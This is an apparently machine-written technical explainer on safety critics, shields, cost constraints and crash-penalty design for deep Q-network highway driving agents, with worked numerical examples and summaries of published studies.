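# Safety Critics and Shields in Deep Q-Learning for Driving: How They Work, What They Cost and Whether They Reduce Collisions

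## How a deep Q-network drives, and where a safety module can be added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates, for each available action, the total future reward of taking it now. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, so the method suits problems with few possible actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks on seven video games and beat earlier methods on six of them. Engineers later applied the method to highway driving, where many decisions are also choices among a few actions. Because a crash on the road can kill, much of the driving research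 adds a safety module, meaning any addition to the DQN, learned or rule-based, that judges the danger of actions.

### The driving task

The agent controls one car, the ego vehicle, among simulated traffic. The Farama Foundation's *Actions*, part of the manual for the open-source simulator highway-env, lists five choices: faster, idle, slower, lane left and lane right. Each sets a target speed or lane, and ordinary controllers then adjust the car's speed and steering to reach it. An unavailable action, such as moving left from the leftmost lane, counts as idle.

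Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev explain the reason for this split in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a study from Ford. An agent that had to learn both the driving decisions and the pedal and steering control might need far more training data. Their agent has 12 actions, which combine four speed choices with three lane choices, and it decides once a second, as in highway-env by default. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), Yan, Cui and colleagues start from the same five actions as highway-env, but they use CARLA, a simulator with fuller vehicle physics, and their agent decides every 0.125 seconds. The interval matters for safety because a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres between decisions one second apart, but less than four metres between decisions 0.125 seconds apart.

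The network's input is a short list of numbers. Yan and colleagues use 29, mostly the positions, speeds and headings of the ego vehicle and its four nearest neighbours. They read these directly from the simulator, so sensor errors don't affect their results.

### How the network learns

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting well from then on. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Yan and colleagues set it to 0.99 per eighth of a second, and Nageshrao and colleagues set it to 0.9 per second. These settings discount rewards at similar rates over time. A reward ten seconds away counts for about 0.45 of its value in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

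Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Training pushes the network's estimates towards agreement with this equation. The DQN loss is the average squared disagreement,

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(y-Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big],\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

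where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. When the episode ends at that step, as it does after a collision, there is no future to add and $y=r$.

$D$ is the replay buffer, which stores past transitions (situation, action, reward, next situation). Training draws random batches from it because consecutive moments of driving are too similar to make good training data. $\theta^-$ contains the weights of the target network, an older copy of the main network that the program refreshes only occasionally so that the target does not shift with every update. To explore, the agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$, which the designer lowers as training proceeds.

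One update in numbers makes this concrete. The default reward in the Farama Foundation's *Highway* settings is −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speed (rising evenly between 20 and 30 m/s) and up to 0.1 for keeping right. The simulator rescales the total so that −1 becomes 0 and the best possible sum, 0.5, becomes 1. A car doing 25 m/s in the leftmost lane earns 0.2 before rescaling and 0.8 after. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that the network currently values "faster" at 7.05, and that the target network's best value in the next situation is 7.5. Then

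$$y=0.8+0.9\times7.5=7.55$$

The error is 0.5 and the squared error 0.25. An update that closes a tenth of the gap lifts the estimate to 7.10. (A real update changes weights that all situations share, so other estimates move a little as well.)

If the same action ends in a collision, the raw reward is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which rescales to 0.13. This is the whole target, with no future reward added. The same one-tenth step lowers the estimate from 7.05 to 6.36. If the estimate for "idle" is 6.3, the agent will still choose "faster" the next time. Nearly all of the drop comes from the lost future reward, and the collision term contributes very little.

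### Why a trained network can still pick a fatal action

A DQN with perfect value estimates can still choose an action that risks a crash. Suppose "faster" is worth 7.55 if nothing goes wrong and 0.13 if it causes a crash, while "idle" is worth 7.40 and carries no risk. "Faster" has the higher expected value whenever its chance of a crash is below about 2%, so the DQN would choose it. The learning has worked, and the fault lies in how the designer weighted speed against collisions in the reward.

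That rate is hard to set. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page gives the usual reward formula as one weight times speed minus another weight times collision. It advises against letting rewards go negative, because an agent that loses points every second it drives may do best by crashing early to end the episode.

Real estimates also tend to be too high, because the maximum in the target tends to select whichever action the network overrates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) derive an average overestimate of $(m-1)/(m+1)$ for $m$ actions when all actions have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With five actions that is 0.67, several times the 0.15 gap between "faster" and "idle" above. An equal overestimate everywhere would do no harm because the ranking of actions would stay the same, but errors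 grow where data are scarce, and the update then passes them back to earlier situations.

Their method, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. On Atari games, this brought the estimates much closer to the true returns. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN reduces overestimation but does not eliminate it.

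The agent has little data on near-collisions. Yan and colleagues cap an episode at 320 decisions and train on batches of 256 transitions. If one episode in ten ended in a collision, collisions would make up roughly one in 3,000 stored transitions, and about one batch in twelve would contain one. As the agent improves, crashes become rarer, and the buffer overwrites the records of earlier ones. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged this limit of their design, which gives every transition equal weight. Nageshrao and colleagues work around it by adding a second buffer for collisions and for actions that their safety check rejected, and they draw from both buffers in training.

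Random exploration also causes crashes during training. In an example from Nageshrao and colleagues, concrete blocks close off a lane, and a randomly exploring agent may have to hit them several times before its estimates reflect the danger. Designers normally switch exploration off in deployment, but the network's estimates for situations that exploration never reached are still guesses.

The same study has some direct evidence that the problem persists after training. The Ford team left their safety check running on a trained agent, with exploration off, and counted how often the check fired over 30,000 further episodes. Continued retraining reduced the count, but never to zero. They suggest two causes, the network's approximation errors and the rigidity of the check's rules. If the second is right, the check sometimes fired when there was no crash to prevent.

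### Cost, and what a limit on it guarantees

One response is to take harm out of the reward altogether. Cost is a signal kept separate from reward that marks harm, for example 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise. Some simulators supply it ready-made; the documentation page MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists cost as its own output at each step. With two signals, the designer can state the task as a constrained Markov decision process: find the policy $\pi$ (the rule for choosing actions) that solves

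$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma_c^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\gamma_c$ is its discount factor and $d$ is the limit. Without discounting, and with a cost of 1 per collision, $d=0.01$ means that at most one episode in a hundred may contain a crash. The advantage is that the designer can set this limit directly, without deciding how many metres per second a collision is worth.

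But the limit applies to an average. If trucks cut in during 1% of episodes, a policy that always hits them but otherwise drives perfectly has an expected cost of 0.01 and still satisfies the constraint. Discounting loosens the constraint further, because with $\gamma_c=0.99$ a collision at the 200th decision adds only 0.13 to the sum. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) attributes the gap between meeting the limit and being safe in every situation to averaging over starting situations, and points out that limiting percentiles instead of means does not close it.

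A stricter formulation limits the cost of every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collision avoidance needs this kind of constraint, because whether two cars overlap depends on the present state and not on an average. But if cost appears only at impact, a limit on the immediate cost forbids only the last action before a crash, when it may be too late to avoid one. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s², the maximum in Yan and colleagues' simulations, needs 75 metres to stop. If that car is 20 metres behind a stationary vehicle and no other lane is open, all five actions lead to a crash, and the decision that caused it was made seconds earlier and incurred zero cost.

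So a useful test of an action has to account for what can happen afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) counts an action as safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and offers a further safe action. A safety critic approximates this test with a function, learned from experience, that estimates the future cost or failure probability of each action.

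### Where a safety module can go

The simplest place to add a safety module is the reward. The designer subtracts points for dangerous situations as well as for collisions, and the DQN trains as before. The designer must still decide how much weight to give safety relative to other goals, such as speed.

Another option is to estimate risk separately and weigh it against reward when the agent chooses an action. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)$, where $Q_c$ is the safety critic and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A designer can fix $\lambda$ by hand, or an algorithm can adjust it until the average cost meets its limit.

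A filter, by contrast, blocks any action that fails its safety check, however much speed that action is expected to gain. An action mask removes the unsafe actions before the DQN picks the best of the rest, while a shield checks the action the DQN has picked and substitutes a fallback if it fails. Krasowski and colleagues list a third method, projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Projection works for steering angles but fits a five-action menu badly, because there is no natural measure of distance between actions such as "slower" and "lane left".

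Designers often combine these. The Ford system uses a rule-based check to replace unsafe actions, and it also stores each rejected action in the collision buffer with the reward for a collision, so that the network learns from the near miss. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty each time the filter intervened improved training, though they tested this on a pendulum and a quadrotor, not on cars.

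Where a builder adds the safety module largely determines what safety they can promise. Penalties and constrained training usually lead to safer policies, but with no formal guarantee. A hard guarantee requires a verified filter and a model that covers everything the surrounding traffic might do. Krasowski and colleagues explain that, in practice, builders often weaken the promise to "legal" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by another driver does not count as a violation. "Guaranteed" safety may therefore mean only legal safety, so the definition is worth checking.

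### Safety in training and safety in deployment

Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for a safe final policy from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe. Unsafe intermediate policies mostly waste time in a simulator, but they rule out training on a physical car.

Good results in one phase are weak evidence of good results in the other. In the highway-merging task of Yan and colleagues, a plain DQN had a collision in every training episode but completed 97.3% of its deployment episodes without one. Heavy exploration right to the end of training may explain the difference. A system in which a rule-based expert takes over from the DQN when danger is near avoided collisions in 94.2% of training episodes, but in only 48.2% of deployment episodes.

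A module that is active during training also changes what the network learns. Nageshrao and colleagues report that without the safety check their agent never learned a decent policy and always ended up colliding, while with the check it converged in about 2,000 episodes. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows a subtler effect with a small decision tree. One branch leads through an unsafe state to a return of 3, with a safe exit just before that state for a return of 1. Another branch is safe throughout and has a return of 2. An agent trained without the filter chooses the first branch to get the 3, and a filter added afterwards can only divert it to the exit, for a return of 1. When the filter is part of the Q-update, the agent learns that it can't get the 3 and chooses the safe branch, for a return of 2.

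## Training a network to estimate the risk of each action

A safety critic can have the same form as a DQN, taking the same inputs and outputting one number per action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by replacing reward with cost in the value function, so anyone with a working DQN already has most of the code. Deciding what the number should mean is harder. The builder has to choose a label for harm, collect dangerous examples, set a discount, choose the policy whose risk the critic estimates, train the network and check it. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a critic that trains smoothly but never gives a useful warning.

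The standard recursion comes from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if situation $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes in the next situation $s'$. A failure has a risk of 1 and ends the episode. In any other situation, the risk is the discounted risk of taking $a'$ in $s'$. Since an episode can fail only once, the risk stays between 0 and 1, and without the discount it would equal the probability of failure.

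Driving simulators usually report a collision after the action that led to it, so it is convenient to attach the label $c$ to the step instead. The training target is then

$$y=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_c\,Q_c(s',a';\theta_c^-)$$

where $\theta_c^-$ is an older copy of the critic's weights, as in a DQN. Suppose that $\gamma_c$ is 0.9, that the critic currently gives "faster" a risk of 0.05, and that it gives the action after that a risk of 0.30. If the step passes without a crash, the target is 0.27, and an update that closes a tenth of the gap raises the estimate to 0.072. If the step ends in a crash, the target is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.145.

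### What counts as harm

The simplest label marks only collisions, which gives the critic's output a plain meaning but leaves very few steps with a 1.

A near-miss label gives the critic more to learn from. One option is a low time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of two seconds. Unlike distance, TTC reflects whether the gap is closing, which matters because a car that is close but pulling away is in less danger than one that is further off and approaching. But TTC misses the danger when two cars follow closely at the same speed. Two cars five metres apart at a steady 30 m/s have an infinite TTC, even though they are too close to be safe.

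*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis on simulated robots, describes a network with one output trained on collision labels and another trained on a graded danger score. The score combines closeness, direction of motion and the share of the next few steps that the robot spends inside a warning zone, with earlier steps counting for more.

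If every step with a TTC below two seconds adds 1 to the total and the episode continues, the discounted total can reach 100 at a discount of 0.99, so a limit of 0.1 on it does not correspond to a 10% probability of any event. The factor $(1-c)$ in the target stops the count at the first near miss, which keeps the output between 0 and 1. The output is then the discounted probability of a near miss, which may be many times the probability of a crash.

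### Collecting dangerous examples

A critic can't learn what a crash looks like from data without crashes. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises a simpler task in a setting where failures do no harm. In fine-tuning, it learns the real task while the critic screens its actions.

Three features of the pre-training are worth copying. First, the agent learns with an algorithm that rewards variety in its actions, so it reaches many kinds of situation. Second, it looks for actions whose estimated risk is just under the permitted limit, which concentrates the data near the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Third, the critic trains on a small separate buffer that holds only recent episodes in which the critic restricted the agent's actions. If it trained on the full history, it could rate a cautious action as dangerous only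 because an early, half-random version of the agent did something reckless straight afterwards.

The results came from three simulated tasks. A point-like agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and roughly three times as often without it. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it the fewest times with the critic, but performed the task worse than with unconstrained learning.

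Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the screened policy stays within its risk limit, but their proof relies on assumptions that driving does not meet. The critic must be exact, the pre-training data must cover everything the agent meets later, and every safe situation must offer an action that keeps the agent safe. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 20 metres behind a stationary vehicle, breaks the last assumption because it has not yet crashed but has no action that will keep it safe.

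Chen and Nan collect examples of dangerous situations more directly. They mix ordinary task behaviour with random, evasive and deliberately collision-seeking behaviour, because a competent policy avoids many of the situations that are most useful for training the critic. This is easy in a traffic simulator, where a scripted driver can crash as often as needed.

### How far ahead the critic looks

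The discount determines how early a warning can come, and it is easy to get wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues list a default discount of 0.7 and a default risk limit of 0.1. Suppose a builder copies both into a system that chooses an action every 0.125 seconds, like Yan and colleagues' agent. The table shows the value of a crash certain to happen on the 16th step, about two seconds away, and the most distant certain crash whose value still reaches 0.1.

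| Discount per step | Value of a certain crash on the 16th step | Most distant certain crash that reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 7th step (0.9 s) |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 22nd step (2.8 s) |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 230th step (29 s) |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the value of a crash two seconds away never reaches a threshold of 0.1, however accurate the critic is. The earliest possible warning comes 0.9 seconds before impact. That is far too late for a car at 30 m/s, which needs 75 metres to stop and, without braking, covers that distance in 2.5 seconds, or 20 steps. Even a discount factor of 0.9 is marginal, because a certain crash on the 20th step has a value of only 0.135, so a crash at that distance must be at least 74% likely to reach the threshold.

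The same discount of 0.7 would be reasonable for an agent that decides once a second, where a crash 2.5 seconds away falls on the third step and has a value of 0.49. An agent that makes eight decisions a second needs a discount of 0.956, the eighth root of 0.7, to keep the same horizon. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the discount and the limit for each task during pre-training, and lowered the discount to 0.65 for the bridge task.

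A discount close to 1 has drawbacks too. Suppose a half-trained policy crashes once in every 1,000 decisions, or in about 27% of episodes of 320 decisions, with the danger spread evenly. With a discount of 0.99, this background danger alone gives every action a risk of about 0.09, so a threshold of 0.1 is barely above the risk on an empty road. With a discount of 0.9, the background risk is only 0.01. A long horizon also means that information about a crash must pass through more updates, each of which adds some error, before it affects the risk estimate for the decision that caused the crash.

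### Whose driving the estimate assumes

The target needs a next action $a'$, and the choice of action changes what the critic measures. Copying the DQN's update with the sign reversed gives the minimum risk over next actions, $\min_{a'}Q_c(s',a')$. The target can instead use the risk of the action the car will actually take.

The difference can be large. Suppose that "faster" takes the ego vehicle into a gap behind a slow truck. In the next situation, "slower" has a risk of 0.02 and "lane left" a risk of 0.40, and the DQN chooses "lane left" because it keeps up speed. With a discount of 0.9, using the minimum gives "faster" a risk of 0.018, while using the DQN's actual choice gives it 0.36. The minimum is the risk under a policy that always picks the safest available action from the next step on. The DQN picks actions by reward, so the minimum can underestimate the risk of its driving.

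If the finished system includes a filter, the training target should account for it. When the filter would block "lane left", the DQN takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value, and the target should use that action's risk. This action is not necessarily the safest, so with a risk limit of 0.1, the DQN may well choose an action with a risk of 0.09 over "slower", which has a risk of 0.02. Chen and Nan build their targets this way during online training, by simulating what the whole guardrail would do in the next situation and using the risk of the resulting action.

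Srinivasan and colleagues intended to do much the same, but according to an appendix, they collected data with the screened policy and computed the targets with next actions from the unscreened one. They compromised in this way because early in training the critic predicted failure for most actions and would have rejected too many safe ones. The resulting estimates overstate the system's real risk, which is safer than understating it.

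The minimum is the right choice in one design, where a separate controller that only minimises risk takes over as soon as the estimate gets too high. That controller is the careful driver that the estimate assumes.

### Why the estimates tend to be too low

Taking a minimum also makes the critic underestimate risk, just as taking a maximum makes a DQN overestimate rewards. Suppose all five actions have a true risk of 0.10 and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The smallest of the five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value, at about 0.04. The update carries this estimate back to the preceding situation, where taking another minimum over new errors would lower it to roughly zero.

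Using the risk of the executed action removes most of this bias as long as the DQN chooses by reward, because errors in its reward estimates are largely unrelated to the critic's errors. A filter brings some of the bias back, because an action whose true risk is above the limit passes only if the critic underestimates that risk. If all five actions have a true risk of 0.15 and the limit is 0.10, errors of the same size give each action a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 58%.

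In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the bias in two established constrained methods by comparing the critic's estimates with the discounted cost that the current policy incurred, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training. Neither method is a form of Q-learning, but both adjust the policy to reduce the estimated cost whenever it exceeds the limit, which favours underestimated actions much as taking a minimum does.

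Gao and colleagues address this by storing unsafe situations from recent driving and adding an extra cost when a new situation resembles them. The agent compares each new situation with its nearest neighbours in that memory, and the closer the match, the more cost it adds. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic has been underestimating risk and falls when it has been overestimating it. They report significantly fewer constraint violations, with task performance similar to that of the methods they compared.

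An earlier approach makes the critic pessimistic on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the loss:

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_c(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The last part is the ordinary squared error. The part in large brackets lowers the estimated risk of actions that appear in the data $D$ and raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy $\pi$ would take. If the policy's actions match those in the data, the two effects cancel. If the policy prefers an action that is rare in the data, the estimated risk of that action rises by an amount that depends on $\alpha$. Across five simulated robot domains, the method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration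 methods.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that making a critic pessimistic everywhere makes its risk estimates too similar for the policy to tell which actions are safer. They apply the pessimism mainly where the critic is uncertain and double it where the predicted cost is above average. In a navigation task with a small simulated car, they compared the slopes of each critic's risk map with the true slopes. The squared error was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for a plain critic and 1.95 for the conservative critic.

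This matters less for a DQN, because the study's agents choose continuous actions by following the critic's slope, whereas a DQN only compares five numbers. The gap between predicted risk in safe and unsafe areas is closer to what a DQN needs, and the conservative critic estimated it best, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new method and 0.09 for the plain critic. The headline reduction of about 40% in violations also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from comparisons with an agent that had no safety critic. In the harder of two button-pressing tasks, where the cost limit was 5, the average cost was 10.30 without a critic, 6.49 with the conservative critic and 6.32 with the new one. The plain critic had the lowest cost, 4.04, but earned only about a third of the reward.

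*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method in which several critics each predict a range of possible future costs instead of a single average. The method pools these predictions, sorts them and discards the lowest, which raises the average. In navigation tasks where costs are rare, the critics underestimated cost early in training and the agents exceeded their cost limits, whichever exploration scheme they used. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. Discarding low predictions did not solve this. It could hinder learning when cost signals were so rare, so they turned it off for those tasks.

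They also tested COX-Q in a driving simulator called SMARTS, with 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The closest comparison is CAL, an earlier method that also uses cautious cost estimates.

| Scenario | Collisions with CAL | Collisions with COX-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 36 | 21 |

COX-Q also explores differently, so the critics may not account for all of the improvement. A third agent with the same kind of critics but another exploration scheme had 97, 18 and 28 collisions, which suggests that the critics matter a good deal. However, that agent ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking episodes, so some of its safety came from making little progress. Each method had only one training run per scenario, the actions were continuous, and COX-Q had more collisions and road departures than CAL during training. The results are encouraging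 for someone building a DQN, but they don't show that the same critics would halve collisions in a five-action system.

### Learning from distances instead of crashes

If crashes are too rare to learn from, the critic can learn from something that every step supplies. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, use the distance $l(s)$ to the nearest obstacle or road edge, counted as negative once the car is past it. Their system, SAGE, updates its critic with

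$$Q_S(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,l(s)+\gamma\,\min\{l(s),\,Q_S(s',a')\}$$

where $a'$ comes from a separate policy trained only to keep the car safe. High values now mean safety. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the value approaches the smallest margin that the car will have from here on if the safety policy drives.

A car travelling at 30 m/s is 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle and can't change lane. It needs 75 metres to stop, so the smallest future margin is −15 metres, even though the present distance looks comfortable. The discount also affects whether the estimate marks this situation as unsafe. If the car brakes at once, makes eight decisions a second, and the calculation runs on to the point where it would come to rest, a discount of 0.99 gives a value of about −6, which correctly marks the situation as unsafe. A discount of 0.9 gives about +34, because the comfortable distances of the first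 second or so dominate the sum.

The rule comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Exact solutions are practical only up to about four or five state variables, and the driving network of Yan and colleagues takes 29 inputs. A neural network can handle that many, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation gives up the hard guarantee. An earlier version of the rule takes the best value over a fixed set of actions, so it fits a DQN directly. It also has the selection problem, because the best of five noisy margin estimates tends to overstate how safe the action is.

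Chen and colleagues compared this distance rule with the plain recursion of Srinivasan and colleagues and with the conservative version, on two small control problems where the safe states are known. All three critics learned from the same randomly generated data. They measured the probability that a critic ranks a random safe state as safer than a random unsafe one. The distance rule scored close to 1 on both problems. The plain recursion did reasonably well on the easier problem but not on the other, a simplified car that can only steer. The conservative version did worse than the plain one on both. The distance rule had some advantage in this comparison, because a distance carries more information than a crash label. However, distances are readily available in a simulator, and many cars already have sensors that measure them.

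In obstacle-avoidance tasks, SAGE had significantly fewer violations than the methods it was compared with but collected less reward. On a simulated racetrack, Chen and colleagues first tried a fixed safety controller based on a simple vehicle model. With this controller, an untrained agent completed nearly 80% of a lap, up from about 5%, at under 10 km/h. As the agent learned to drive faster, the controller's hard braking made the car spin, and the agent completed less of the lap. The learned safety policy recovered more smoothly and did better than both alternatives.

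### Predicted violations as an input

All the critics so far use risk estimates to rate actions. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested a framework called SRPL, which instead gives the policy a risk prediction as an extra input. A network predicts how many steps remain until the next collision or road departure.

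After each episode, the program works backwards and labels every situation with the number of steps to the next violation, up to 60. The network then learns, without recursion, to sort situations into 30 bins of two steps each. This avoids having to choose a discount, and a prediction such as "probably within ten steps" is easier to inspect than a discounted risk. But the prediction describes the situation, not the individual actions, so it isn't enough by itself to determine which action a filter should block.

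Keswani and Bhattacharyya added SRPL to five algorithms that, unlike Q-learning, adjust a steering and acceleration policy directly. They replayed recorded traffic in the MetaDrive simulator, using 5,000 training and 1,000 test scenarios from each of two public datasets, Waymo's Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. On the Waymo data, the average cost fell for four of the five algorithms, and the success rate rose for four. On nuPlan, the average cost fell for three algorithms and rose for two, in one case from 2.49 to 5.17, and the success rate fell for three.

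SRPL's benefit was clearest when noise was added to the simulated distance sensor. At fairly low noise levels, the cost of one algorithm, CPO, rose from about 2 to over 10, but with SRPL it stayed below 3. Many of the other differences count as statistically significant, but the tests compare results scenario by scenario, so they show that two sets of trained agents differ, not that a new training run would differ in the same direction. It is not known whether the extra input would help a DQN.

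### When the crashes stop

A critic that prevents crashes also reduces the number of crashes it can learn from. A replay buffer of 50,000 steps holds about 156 episodes of 320 decisions. If one episode in ten ends in a crash, the buffer contains about 16 crashes, but if only one in 200 does, it will often contain none. Once every label in the buffer is 0, the recursion's only solution is zero risk everywhere, and each round of updates moves the estimates closer to zero. The filter then stops intervening, the crashes return, and the critic has to learn about them again. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier method, Intrinsic Fear, which was designed to prevent such periodic catastrophes. The memory of unsafe situations in Gao and colleagues' own method would not solve the problem, because it keeps only examples from the previous round of driving.

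Filtering also hides cases where the critic overestimates risk. If it wrongly blocks a safe lane change, the car never makes it, so no data arrive to correct the estimate. Nageshrao and colleagues stored rejected actions as collisions, which is reasonable when fixed rules do the rejecting. With a learned critic, this would train the critic on its own estimates as if they were observed collisions.

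The usual remedy is to keep crashes in a separate buffer that newer data can't overwrite, and to run some episodes with the filter off. But sampling heavily from this buffer makes the critic overestimate risk. If an action leads to a crash 10% of the time, and training samples each crash ten times as often as each uneventful outcome, the critic will learn a risk of 53%. Giving each crash a tenth of the weight in the loss corrects this.

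The reward network can also lose its ability to distinguish between actions in dangerous situations. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ordinary DQN agents in highway-env and tracked this ability by measuring the variance of the Q-values across the five actions. A high variance means that the network's predicted return depends strongly on which action is chosen. They built four scenarios in which traffic hems in the ego vehicle, and tested saved copies of five agents on them throughout training.

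The variance rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four scenarios as random exploration faded. The reward kept improving, so the usual learning curve did not show the change. With a schedule that reduced exploration only when the average reward improved, the agents kept the distinction in three of the four scenarios.

The study doesn't establish that the forgetful agents crashed more often. The variance of reward estimates is also an imperfect measure of danger because, as Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues point out, it can be high when the network is unsure. Their explanation is that agents need varied experience in critical situations. In a companion experiment with a maze, both kinds of agent passed through the dangerous gap about equally often, so the number of visits can't explain the difference. The agents that forgot had tried the fatal moves more often, but mostly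 in the first 750 of 2,000 episodes. The replay buffer may have since discarded those examples, though the experiment did not test this.

### Checking the critic

The training loss is a poor measure of the critic's accuracy. If one step in 3,000 is a crash, a critic that always outputs zero has a tiny average error. A better check compares predictions with outcomes, as Gao and colleagues did. In a simulator, the builder can save a situation, force each of the five actions, and let the complete system continue driving many times with different random traffic. Estimating a 10% crash probability to within two percentage points takes about 860 runs per action, so this is feasible for a few dozen situations but not for thousands.

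For wider coverage, the builder can group decisions from ordinary test episodes by predicted risk and compare each group's predictions with its results. Among decisions with a predicted risk near 0.10, the average discounted outcome should also be near 0.10. Ranking scores, like the one Chen and colleagues used, don't measure this agreement. A critic that predicts half the true risk in every situation still ranks the situations correctly, but it will let dangerous actions past a fixed limit. The builder should test the steps just before crashes separately, because the much larger number of uneventful steps can hide a large error there.

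It also helps to repeat these checks on a fixed set of dangerous situations during training, as Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues did with their four scenarios. If the estimated risk in those situations falls along with the collision rate, the critic may be forgetting, and the builder can restore an earlier copy or add crash data before collisions rise again.

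## Discouraging risky actions with a penalty

The simplest way to use a risk estimate is to multiply it by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the expected reward. Suppose that in some situation a DQN expects a reward of 10 from "faster", 8 from "idle" and 6 from "slower", leaving crashes out of account, and that the three actions carry crash risks of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, their scores are

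$$10-0.30\lambda,\qquad 8-0.05\lambda,\qquad 6-0.01\lambda$$

"Faster" has the highest score until $\lambda$ reaches 8, where it ties with "idle" at 7.6. "Idle" then scores highest until $\lambda$ reaches 50, where it ties with "slower" at 5.5, and above 50 the car slows down.

Any weight between 8 and 50 gives the same sensible choice here, but the range changes with the situation. If an open lane ahead raises the reward of "faster" to 15, the car switches to "idle" only at a weight of 28. A car with a weight of 20 would then accept a 30% risk of crashing, because the penalty discourages risk without setting an upper limit on it.

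As with reward estimates, an error in the critic's risk estimates can change the car's choice only if it differs between actions. If the critic estimates the risk of "faster" as 0.10 instead of 0.30, the car keeps choosing "faster" until the penalty weight reaches 40.

### A fixed collision penalty

The oldest version subtracts a fixed number $P$ from the reward at every collision and needs no second network. This lowers an action's Q-value by $P$ times its discounted probability of a crash, so a perfectly trained DQN would reproduce the scores above with $\lambda=P$. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that designers set $P$ by hand. Some designers make it grow with the speed at impact.

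Most published reward functions for autonomous driving seem to set the crash penalty far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared the total undiscounted reward of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine published reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

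They then asked how often a car could crash before each reward function would rate driving as no better than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than they estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard is unfair.)

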